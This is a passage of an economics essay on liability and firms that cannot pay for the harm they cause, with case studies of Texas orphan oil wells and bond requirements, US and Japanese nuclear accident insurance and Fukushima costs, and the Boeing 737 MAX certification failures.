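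UK Finance wants Ofcom, the communications regulator, to impose stronger duties on high-risk platforms, and wants technology and telecoms companies to help pay for fraud prevention. Ray has also accused platforms of profiting from fraudulent advertisements, in Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud*. The banks would obviously benefit from sharing the cost, but the receiving firms' response to the rule supports their argument. Like the platforms, those firms were well placed to see the fraud and owed nothing for it, and they improved when they had to pay half. For now, the Payment Systems Regulator plans to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use, though the bank rankings suggest that publication alone will change little.

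## Texas oil wells and nuclear plants: accidents too costly for the operator to pay for

British banks always had the money to refund fraud victims, and the 2024 rule changed which of them owed it. A small oil company, by contrast, may have no money left when it has to seal its wells or clean up its spills, even though the law already makes it responsible for both.

### When the harm is larger than the firm

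Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) is the standard analysis of injurers who cannot pay for the harm they cause. An injurer with $30,000 to lose treats an accident that does $100,000 of harm exactly like one that does $30,000. The operator in the earlier model, which had $30 million in assets and faced $100 million of harm, was in the same position and took no care.

Strict liability does not solve this problem, because a firm cannot pay more than it has. If a court doubled the damages to $200 million, the firm would still lose only $30 million. In Shavell's model, injurers under strict liability take no care if their assets are low enough, and more care as their assets grow. Negligence works somewhat better, as it did in the earlier example. But Shavell assumed that care takes effort rather than money. When a firm close to bankruptcy spends money on care, some of that money would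 otherwise have gone to its victims, so care is cheaper for the firm. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that strict liability can then induce more care than negligence.

A firm that could not pay for a major accident has little reason to insure against one. Seven tenths of the premium for $100 million of cover would pay for losses that the firm would otherwise leave with its victims. The state can make the cover compulsory, and the effect on safety then depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful the firm is and set the premium accordingly.

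In the earlier example, $2 million of care cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 0.5%. An insurer that can check the precautions will charge a careless operator $5 million and a careful one $500,000. Care then saves the operator $4.5 million in premiums, so it takes full care even with only $30 million of its own. An insurer that cannot check has to charge everyone the same, so care saves the operator nothing and it takes none. This is worse than having no insurance if the operator has $60 million at stake, because without a policy it would have taken basic care. Shavell thought an insurer could easily verify that a nuclear utility had installed a safety device, but might have no idea how well it trained its staff.

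Even badly priced insurance improves the decision about whether to run the plant at all. Without insurance, the careless operator with $30 million expects to lose $1.5 million to accidents, so it will run any plant that earns more than that. A $5 million premium makes it close plants that are worth less than the harm they do.

Governments can also require a minimum level of assets. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) shows that such a rule keeps out the parties with the least to lose without making those who remain less careful. It also keeps out some who should take part. Someone with $8,000 might gain $12,000 from an activity with a 1% chance of causing $1 million in harm. The gain exceeds the expected harm of $10,000, but this person could neither meet an asset test nor pay the premium for full cover.

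### The Texas bond requirement

When an oil well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it, usually with cement. An unplugged well can leak oil, brine and methane and contaminate drinking water. If the operator has gone bankrupt or disappeared, the well becomes an orphan and the state has to plug it.

In June 2001 the Texas legislature passed a law requiring every driller to post financial security. The Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in the state, put it into force in March 2002. A driller can post cash, a letter of credit or a bond. With a bond, a surety company charges the driller a premium and promises to pay the state if the driller does not plug its wells. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that surety companies base the premium on the driller's safety record and ability to cover environmental costs, so a careful driller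 should pay less.

That article makes the law sound more demanding than it was by describing it as requiring insurance for damage beyond the driller's own assets. The Texas Statutes let a driller cover all its wells with a single bond of $25,000 for up to ten wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99, and $250,000 for 100 or more. The damage from polluting an aquifer can cost far more than even the largest of these bonds.

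Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied the effects of this limited requirement. He matched the regulator's records on 10,489 operators, including monthly output for each oil and gas lease from 1993 to 2012, with records of orphan wells and rule violations. Four fifths of the operators took in less than about $1 million a year. The smallest fifth took in less than $27,000, so the smallest blanket bond was roughly equal to a year's revenue for them.

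Each company had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, in a month the regulator had assigned. So in the summer of 2002, some companies had posted security and others had not, for reasons unrelated to how they ran their wells. In an online appendix, Boomhower reports no sign that companies shifted their renewal dates, and no difference in size between companies with different renewal months.

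The table gives his estimates of the share of companies leaving the industry each year, with years running from March to February.

| Companies by output | 2001, before the requirement | 2002, as it took effect | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Third fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

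The requirement added roughly 5 to 7 percentage points to an exit rate of about 10% across all companies, but it made no clear difference among the largest fifth.

Small companies that stayed also produced less. Output among the smallest four fifths of companies fell by about 5% once they had to post security. The same comparison in neighbouring years showed a fall of only 1%, too small to distinguish from chance. In the year the rule took effect, 15.6% of the leases held by the smallest three fifths of companies passed to another operator, compared with the usual 9%. Among their most productive leases, 12.8% changed operator, compared with the usual 3.9%. Boomhower concludes that most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records, and that some high-cost production stopped.

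Companies that left the industry abandoned about 16 orphan wells a month before the change and about three a month after it. Orphan wells per lease fell by about 65% overall and 76% among the smaller companies. The database omits wells that the state has since plugged, so the comparison would overstate the decline if Texas had plugged bonded companies' wells more quickly than those of earlier companies. Boomhower sees no reason to suspect that it did.

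Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter overall and by a third among smaller companies, with no meaningful change among large drillers. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well uncontrolled, fell by 69% relative to the number of active rigs, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison. The blowout result is the weakest because blowouts are rare and Boomhower could not reliably match them to companies, so he cannot tell whether small drillers caused the improvement.

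For violations and blowouts, he dates the change from June 2001, when the law passed, although nobody had to post security until the following March. A driller that expected to apply for a bond had a reason to clean up its record in advance, which would explain early improvement. Still, dating the change from the law's passage gives weaker evidence than using renewal dates set by the regulator. The result for orphan wells does not have this problem, and the estimate using Louisiana was almost identical to the one using Texas alone.

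### Who had been relying on bankruptcy

A company that leaves when it has to post $25,000 may have been depending on bankruptcy to avoid its clean-up costs, or it may have been an honest business that was short of cash, like the person with $8,000 in the example above. Exits alone don't show which.

Other results favour the first explanation. According to the American Economic Association, the drillers with the worst environmental records were the ones that left. If the rule had mainly removed careful companies that could not raise the money, orphan wells per lease should not have fallen so sharply. Since larger companies were willing to take over the good leases, at least part of the small companies' advantage probably came from costs they did not expect to pay, rather than from running old wells better. Some careful small drillers must have left too, though the study cannot show how many.

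Boomhower also roughly estimated the damage at $120,000 per orphan well in 2012 dollars, so 13 fewer orphans a month would save about $19 million a year. Nearly all of the $120,000 is for the risk to groundwater. That part is based on a survey of what Texan households would pay to avoid contamination, so the estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. The state's cost of plugging the well makes up less than a tenth of the total.

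A bond also helps least when the damage is to groundwater. *Inside Climate News' A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland’s Water Reserve (2026)* describes how the city of Midland blamed a disposal well belonging to Heritage Standard, a Dallas company, for salt in an aquifer the city was keeping in reserve. The regulator ordered the company to clean up. The company filed for bankruptcy in 2010, and the clean-up is still going on. The state also has to plug six wells the company left behind.

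### How far the bonds fall short

Texas now has more orphan wells than before the fall in oil prices during the pandemic. The Railroad Commission of Texas' *2025 Oilfield Cleanup Program Annual Report* (2025) counts 6,208 in August 2020 and 10,029 in August 2025. *State Managed Well Plugging Activities* (Lindley, 2026), a memo from the same agency, gives a count of 12,185 for July 2026. The regulator attributes much of the rise to volatile energy markets, and the count also changes when operators file their paperwork late. The financial security that operators must post has also lost most of its real value, because the legislature has not changed the amounts since 1991.

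A driller that bonds its wells individually posts $2 for each foot of depth. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* reports that the regulator put the average cost of plugging at about $16 a foot in 2024, and at more than $46 in one part of West Texas. According to Lindley's figures, the state plugged 1,690 wells in the first eleven months of the 2026 fiscal year, at an average of about $56,000 each. At those wells' average depth, individual bonds would have provided about $6,000 a well. Blanket bonds, which cover multiple wells, can provide even less per well. A company with 400 wells posts $625 for each.

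In the model of care, a company with no other assets that has posted $6,000 in security against a $56,000 bill bears about a tenth of the cost. It has a strong incentive to forfeit the bond, because doing so saves it $50,000.

ProPublica compared the $565 million in security that Texas holds with the projected $37.9 billion cost of plugging and cleaning up all its unplugged wells. The security would cover less than 2% of that cost, but the gap overstates the public's likely bill because solvent companies will plug many of these wells themselves. In *Plugging orphaned wells is a top priority for Railroad Commission of Texas*, Wang (2026), the regulator's executive director, says that operators plug about 86% of wells. If they kept doing so, the remaining 14% would cost around $5.3 billion, still about nine times the security. Operators accounted for about 80% of the wells plugged in the 2026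 fiscal year to July.

Companies can also pass the liability on before it falls due. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states and found that low-revenue wells change hands most often and tend to go to companies with lower revenues. NBER's summary of their work, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), reports that idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later. The gap was about 9 points for wells that large companies sold to small ones. Transferred wells produced about as much oil as the others. Avoiding liability is therefore probably a good part of the motive, since small buyers would be expected to get more oil from old wells if they were better at running them.

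One such buyer in New Mexico, Remnant, took over several hundred old wells and filed for bankruptcy within four years. ProPublica estimates that cleaning up after Remnant and a related company could cost the state $67 million. The companies had posted $1.5 million in security to cover cleanup. The wells had earned about $2 billion over their lifetimes, mostly for earlier owners.

An owner can also put off plugging a well by keeping it producing a little oil. Under Texas rules, an oil well counts as active if it produces one barrel a month for twelve months, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Is Lousy With Podunk Oil Wells, Creating Headaches for Landowners* (2026). One operator in that article says its wells comply with the rules and that it is struggling to break even, let alone pay for plugging.

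New Mexico has since moved much closer to full security. In July 2026 its regulator voted to require $150,000 in security for each well at high risk of abandonment (Bowling 2026, *New Mexico commission approves updated oil and gas cleanup rules*). Plugging a typical orphan well there costs the state about $167,000. A 2023 bill in the Texas Legislature would have raised the smallest blanket bond only from $25,000 to $40,000, and the largest to $400,000.

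The oil industry provides most of the money in Texas's clean-up fund through fees and permits, although the legislature added $100 million of public money in 2025, according to Cowan (2026), in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars*. So drillers who plug their wells are paying for those who do not. Because thousands of operators share the cost, none gains much by monitoring another. Owners of American nuclear plants also share the cost of one another's failures, but there are fewer than a hundred reactors, and each owner could owe a great deal.

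### How the United States insures its reactors

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when private insurers would cover a reactor owner for no more than $60 million. The Act added $500 million of federal money and capped liability at the total. Congress has since replaced the federal money with payments from the industry. In March 2024 it extended the scheme by forty years, to the end of 2065.

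In the United States, claims after a nuclear accident go first to the reactor's insurance. The policy covers anyone who might be liable, including the companies that designed the reactor or supplied its parts. Victims can therefore collect from one place, and suppliers face little financial risk from lawsuits. Japan and many other countries instead make the operator the only party that victims can sue. After a serious release of radiation, an American operator also has to give up most of its usual defences, so its liability is close to strict.

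Large plants have carried $500 million of this private cover per site since January 2024. If claims exceed that, the owner of every large reactor in the country must contribute, whichever reactor had the accident. This contribution is called the retrospective premium because owners pay it only after an accident. Since the 2023 inflation adjustment, it has been up to $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5% for legal costs. An owner pays no more than about $25 million of the premium per reactor in any year. With around 95 reactors in the scheme, the two layers total about $16 billion.

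Liability is capped at that amount. If the harm is greater, the Act commits Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it finds necessary to compensate the public fully. Congress could use tax revenue, impose a new charge on the industry, or leave victims without full compensation. The Supreme Court upheld an earlier and much lower cap in 1978, partly because of this commitment.

No accident has drawn on the second layer of Price-Anderson coverage. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses. Cleaning up the wrecked reactor cost about $1 billion, which does not count as harm to the public under the act.

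### Whether the cap subsidises risk

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act argue that its liability cap creates a judgment-proof problem by law, because owners don't have to pay for harm above the cap. An accident that did $100 billion of harm off the site would leave about $84 billion uncovered, and owners have no financial reason to prevent that part of the harm. They also pay no insurance premium for it, which makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is.

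Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that the free cover was worth about $22 million a year for each reactor under the rules Congress adopted in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their method in 1998 and cut the figure to about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office put it at around $600,000 in 2008, less than 1% of the cost of nuclear electricity.

The estimates differ so much because nobody knows how likely a very large accident is. If the chance of a $100 billion accident at a given reactor is one in 100,000 a year, the subsidy for the uncovered part is worth $840,000 a year. If the chance is one in 10,000, the subsidy is worth $8.4 million. Either way, it is small beside the several hundred million dollars a year that a large reactor earns, so it probably has little effect on whether a company keeps one running.

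These figures measure money, not how safely owners run their plants. No study shows that the cap has made American owners less careful, and such a study would be hard to do because the cap has applied to every reactor for as long as the industry has existed. Repealing the cap would also achieve less than critics hope, because an owner with $10 billion in assets still couldn't pay for a $100 billion accident.

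The shared layer weakens the owner's incentive more than the cap does. If an accident used up the whole $16 billion, a company with a single reactor would pay about $166 million of it, or 1%, even if its own negligence caused the accident. Owners of the other reactors would pay nearly all the rest. A careless owner therefore stands to lose less from compensating the public than from losing the reactor and its future earnings and paying for the cleanup, as Three Mile Island showed.

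That private stake does seem to affect safety. Starting in the late 1990s, about half of American reactors passed from utilities whose prices the state regulated to companies that earned money only by selling power. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared the two groups and found that safety improved at the reactors that changed hands, although some officials had feared that the new owners would cut corners. An unplanned shutdown now cost the owner revenue. However, her measures cover fairly common events, such as shutdowns and rule violations. They don't show whether owners took more of the precautions that matter only in a once-in-10,000-years accident, which do nothing for this year's output.

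### Owners who police one another

Defenders of the scheme see the shared layer as its main strength. Each owner could owe $158 million per reactor for another owner's mistake, so each has a reason to find out how the others run their plants. Unlike the public, owners employ people who can judge how well a plant is run. Some proposals for insuring AI developers borrow the shared layer.

The nuclear industry has its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which utilities set up in 1979, within months of Three Mile Island. Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes engineers on loan from other companies. The team watches operators at work, compares what it sees with the best practice elsewhere and grades the plant. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but at a private meeting of chief executives it tells them how their plants rank. The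 industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves, takes the grades into account when it sets premiums. In Shavell's terms, the insurer can observe care, including the training he thought would be hardest to observe.

*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by Joseph Rees, describes how the pressure works. In 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years. It now told the company's board that the rest of the industry considered the recovery plan inadequate, and the chairman and the president soon left. The episode shows that peers can force out managers, but INPO's private criticism had achieved little until a regulator with legal powers stepped in.

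The industry's record improved greatly over the same period. The typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year in 1980, and less than once a year by the late 1990s. INPO deserves some of the credit, but its share is hard to isolate. The regulator had also tightened its rules and put more inspectors into plants after Three Mile Island, and every reactor belonged to INPO, so there are no non-member reactors to compare. Peer review has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found damage that neither INPO nor the regulator had caught: acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining.

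The retrospective premium probably doesn't explain why utilities founded INPO. The premium was then at most $5 million per reactor, and utilities were much more afraid that another accident would turn the public against nuclear power and lead the government to close their plants.

Even today's premium gives an owner only a weak motive to monitor other plants. Suppose that inspecting a badly run plant halves its yearly chance of an accident that exhausts the fund, from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000. The owner of one other reactor would then save about $8,000 a year in expected premiums. All the other owners together would save nearly $800,000, enough to pay for some joint inspections but not for an institute with hundreds of staff. A year's closure would cost each of them hundreds of millions. Mutual monitoring in the nuclear industry looks real and useful, but it seems to depend mainly on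 the fear of losing the whole business. A shared premium of this size would probably produce much less monitoring in an industry whose members expected to carry on as usual after a rival's accident.

### Who paid for Fukushima

Under a 1961 law, nuclear operators in Japan had strict liability with no cap, and they had to hold ¥120 billion of security for each site. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, three reactors melted down and more than 100,000 people left their homes. The law exempted operators from liability for damage caused by an exceptionally grave natural disaster, but the government refused to apply the exemption, so the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was liable for all the damage.

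TEPCO had net assets of roughly ¥2.5 trillion in the year before the accident. The government's estimate of the total cost, revised in 2023, is ¥23.4 trillion, including ¥8 trillion for dismantling the reactors. The remaining ¥15.4 trillion, for compensation, decontamination and storing contaminated soil, is about $100 billion, or six times what the American scheme could raise. On these figures, TEPCO could have covered about a tenth of the total cost, even though its liability was legally unlimited.

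Private insurers had excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, so even the first ¥120 billion came from the state, under an indemnity contract. The government then created a public fund that makes interest-free loans to TEPCO for compensation, and in 2012 it bought a majority of the voting shares for ¥1 trillion. TEPCO is repaying the fund over decades out of its earnings. Japan's other nuclear companies also contribute every year, and pass much of the cost on to their customers. A charge for using the power grid, introduced in 2020, is meant to raise another ¥2.4 trillion over forty years, including from households that buy their electricity from companies with no reactors. Taxes on energy pay for storing the contaminated soil. The government hopes to recover the cost of decontamination by selling its TEPCO shares at a profit, but their price would have to rise a long way.

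The other operators' contributions resemble the American retrospective premium, but Japan introduced them only after the accident, so they gave nobody a reason to question TEPCO's sea defences beforehand.

In 2008 TEPCO's own engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, far above the plant's defences, but managers asked for more research instead of building a wall. Moral hazard is one explanation, since the company could never have paid for most of the harm. But the accident also destroyed a valuable plant and wiped out about nine tenths of TEPCO's market value, and those losses alone would have justified a wall if its managers had believed the calculation. They may simply have thought such a wave too unlikely, and higher damages would not have corrected that mistake.

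TEPCO's shareholders lost most of their investment but kept their shares. The state kept the company out of bankruptcy, which spared its banks and bondholders from losses. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company ¥13.3 trillion, far more than they could pay. The Tokyo High Court overturned the order in June 2025.

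## The Boeing 737 MAX: a manufacturer that helped certify its own aircraft

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Unlike TEPCO after Fukushima, Boeing could pay for the crashes, which cost it far more than preventing them would have. Aviation also had the safety standards, enforcement and liability that Saeri and colleagues found missing in AI. Boeing's failure to prevent the crashes is therefore hard to explain if companies take too little care only when somebody else bears the loss.

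### What the software did

The MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that regulators first certified in 1967. It had larger engines in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to compensate. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

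The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS relied on only one. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down for up to ten seconds at a time, even though the aircraft was flying normally. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go. To stop it for good, they had to cut electric power to the stabiliser with two other switches.

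In October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX, and the sensor gave false readings on the next flight. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to use the cutout switches, and they landed safely. The captain's log entry did not mention the switches. The next day MCAS activated more than 20 times as a different crew tried to counter it, before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX failed just after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed within six minutes, killing 157 people.

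These details come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, and it often reads as an argument against Boeing. But it draws on about 600,000 pages of records, including Boeing's emails, and Indonesian and American accident investigators also criticised the design.

### What pilots and airlines were missing

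Boeing developed the MAX to compete with Airbus's A320neo and promised airlines that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to it without simulator training. Under a 2011 contract, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines at least $1 million per aircraft if the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had required such training. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing almost $400 million on this contract alone.

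The chief project engineer told the committee that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective". In 2013 managers rejected an extra check on airspeed readings, partly because it might have put that objective at risk. The same year, staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, emphasising a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

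In March 2016 managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval with the request. The FAA later accepted a computer course that it expected to take about two hours.

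Some foreign airlines asked about simulator training anyway. Boeing's chief technical pilot talked at least one of them out of it and told a colleague that he had saved the company "a sick amount of $$$$". Bloomberg later identified the airline as Lion Air.

Boeing also knew from August 2017 that a standard warning, meant to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed, was inoperative on more than 80% of the fleet. It planned to fix the problem in 2020 and did not tell airlines or the FAA until after the Lion Air crash. The manual it gave Lion Air in August 2018 described the warning as if it worked.

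Passengers cannot inspect an aircraft's software, so they rely on pilots and airlines to notice when something is wrong. Pilots share the danger, but this gave passengers little protection because Boeing had not told pilots that the system existed.

### Inspectors on Boeing's payroll

The FAA was supposed to scrutinise aircraft because passengers could not. For more than 50 years it has let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf, because it has limited staff and the manufacturers' engineers know the products best. Regulators in other countries do the same. Boeing paid these employees, whom it called authorised representatives, but they were meant to represent the FAA when they checked whether a design met the agency's rules.

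The FAA originally delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. That month Boeing surveyed its certification representatives and found that 39% had felt "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Inspectors whose careers depend on the company have a reason to keep quiet about hidden actions that an independent inspector could reveal to outsiders.

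In 2015 one of Boeing's representatives asked whether the failure of a single sensor could make MCAS activate when it shouldn't. In 2016 another raised concerns about faulty readings and repeated activations. Their colleagues dismissed the concerns, and the committee found no sign that the FAA heard about them.

At least four representatives also knew about a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The test pilot called the result "catastrophic". The result appeared in six internal Boeing documents, but no rule required Boeing to give it to the FAA, and the company found no record of having done so.

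Investigators disagreed about how much delegation was to blame. In January 2020, a committee appointed by the US Secretary of Transportation defended the delegation system and doubted that certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would have made it safer. But a panel that included foreign regulators found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

The FAA also had problems that ending delegation would not have solved. Its offices shared information poorly, and its managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, including over the MAX's rudder cables. Even after the Lion Air crash, an internal FAA review drafted in early 2019 concluded that Boeing had complied with the rules on MCAS. Even with more inspectors, the FAA might have missed the danger, though they would have been much more likely to catch it if someone had shown them the ten-second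 test.

### Blaming the pilots

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how, when people and automated systems share control, the nearest human operator can take the blame for an accident despite having had little control over what the system did. This protects the technology and the people behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a collision.

One of Elish's examples is Three Mile Island, where early newspaper reports blamed human error. Operators had shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. But their control room had no direct gauge of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Elish accepts that operators make mistakes, but she objects to accounts that leave out the designers, managers and regulators.

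The early response to the Lion Air crash fits this description well. In November 2018 Boeing and the FAA both sent pilots notices referring them to an existing emergency procedure, without naming MCAS. The FAA had deleted the name from its draft, later explaining that an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the notice was clearly insufficient, because an MCAS failure looked different in the cockpit from the fault the procedure described. After the second crash, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, still said that the pilots had not "completely" followed procedures.

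He had some grounds for saying so. Indonesian investigators listed the Lion Air crew's handling of the emergency among nine contributing factors, along with poor maintenance. The Ethiopian crew did use the cutout switches, but they had left the engines near take-off power, and the plane was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand. They turned its electric power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

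Boeing's safety case relied on pilots identifying the fault within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not allowed for the many other alarms that the same faulty sensor would set off. If ordinary crews are likely to make a mistake in those conditions, that mistake is part of the risk of the design. Early accounts were therefore wrong to clear the aircraft by treating the pilots' errors as a separate cause.

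Pilots were blamed at first, but the main official reports of 2019 and 2020 concentrated on MCAS and its approval. The delay still mattered because the FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In December 2018 the agency estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. On 1 March 2019, nine days before the second crash, Boeing's share price closed at a record high.

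### Why the prospect of huge losses did not prevent the crashes

In January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the grounding at about $18.6 billion, not counting cancelled orders. American transport officials value preventing a death at roughly $10 million when they assess safety rules, which comes to about $3.5 billion for the 346 people killed. By this measure, Boeing's loss was about five times the harm to the victims, mostly through higher production costs and payments to airlines. In the earlier model of care, the share of the harm that Boeing bore was well above 1, so it should have taken full care.

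Full care would also have cost Boeing fairly little. The second sensor was already on the aircraft, and the revised MCAS compares the two. Simulator training would have cost more, but even the full $400 million Boeing would have owed Southwest was only about 2% of the eventual loss. On that contract alone, the training would have paid for itself if it had cut the chance of such a disaster by a little over two percentage points. The real threshold was higher, because Boeing might have lost sales to other airlines.

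The loss that matters in the model is the one a company expects, and Boeing may have expected a much smaller loss. The record share price suggests that investors thought one crash by a foreign airline, which many people blamed on its pilots, would do little lasting damage. A moral crumple zone can contribute to moral hazard, because a manufacturer that expects pilots to take the blame also expects to pay less. But even a small chance of a worldwide grounding should have justified using the second sensor.

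Another explanation is that the managers who made the decisions did not bear the company's losses. Suppose a manager will receive $200,000 for meeting a deadline, and skipping a test to meet it adds a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that would cost the manager $5 million. The manager gains by skipping the test, because the expected loss is only $5,000, but the company's expected loss, on an $18.6 billion disaster, is $18.6 million.

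Boeing's rewards showed some signs of moral hazard. The company gave Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, restricted stock options after the MAX's first flight in 2016 as a reward for keeping to schedule. By the time of the Lion Air crash, he and the head of the MAX programme had moved to other jobs at Boeing. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, lost his job in December 2019 but left with about $62 million in stock and pension benefits. Boeing's directors settled a shareholder lawsuit for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

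Paying managers in shares does not fully solve this problem, because share prices reflect only the dangers that investors know about. Investors have sued Boeing for allegedly hiding safety problems with the MAX, though an appeals court reversed their class certification in July 2026, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*. Incentives can explain why Boeing's managers cared so much about the schedule, but not why nobody stopped them, since managers throughout the industry have bonuses and deadlines and their aircraft rarely crash. The committee's evidence does not show anyone at Boeing knowingly accepting a likely crash in return for a reward.

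Part of the reason is that warnings did not reach people with the power to act. When Teal approved the MCAS redesign, he did not know that it used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He was responsible for the major design decisions but did not supervise any engineers. He told the committee that "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me".

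In 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the MAX, urged the head of the 737 programme to pause production because tired staff and schedule pressure were affecting quality. After the Lion Air crash he wrote to Muilenburg and then to every member of the board. A company lawyer spoke to him, but he said the board never replied. The committee found no evidence that factory faults contributed to either crash, but his account shows how Boeing handled bad news.

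The simplest explanation is that Boeing's engineers and managers thought MCAS was safe. In June 2016, when a representative asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, an engineer replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. The answer was wrong, but it does not sound like an attempt to hide a known danger. Boeing's behaviour after the first crash also suggests that it believed MCAS was safe. In January 2019 it told the FAA that MCAS did not affect flight safety and proposed that pilots only read about it. If Boeing had expected a second crash, it would have had an overwhelming financial reason to stop the flights.

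The mistake was hardly innocent, though, because Boeing's commercial aims had discouraged the work that might have corrected it. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, point out that incentives can draw effort away from assessing risks, since assessment adds cost and delays projects. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of possible failures after the 2016 redesign. A new analysis might have forced it to tell regulators and pilots about MCAS, which would have put at risk its promise that pilots would not need simulator training.

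Taking care includes finding out how dangerous a product is, and an organisation can neglect this without anyone deciding to endanger passengers. That seems the best explanation of what happened with the 737 MAX. Managers had strong reasons to avoid bad news, and the people who had it could not make them listen. A larger fine for Boeing would have done little about either problem.

### New rules for certification

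Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. The FAA has to review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical new design feature. It also approves each authorised representative at large manufacturers and can fine supervisors who interfere with the representatives' work.

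These provisions address the failures in the MAX case quite directly. Boeing would now find it much harder to keep the ten-second test from the FAA, and a manager who pressures a representative risks a personal penalty. But in December 2022, Congress exempted two new versions of the MAX from a deadline for modern cockpit alerting systems, on condition that Boeing add other safety features.

The law did not quickly change how Boeing worked. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The next month, an expert panel set up under the Act reported that Boeing's staff did not see the commitment to safety that its senior managers described, and that representatives could still face retaliation. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, partly for interfering with safety officials' independence, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal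 of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). The FAA said that an employee had pressed a representative to approve a 737 MAX that did not meet standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. The representative refused, which is how the system is supposed to work. The same month, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for its own new aircraft.

### How the criminal case ended

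The US Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the FAA, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company paid $2.5 billion and improved its compliance. About 70% of the money was compensation for airlines. The Alaska Airlines accident happened two days before the three years were due to end, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), an article by the families' lawyer, Paul Cassell. In May 2024 prosecutors decided Boeing had broken the agreement.

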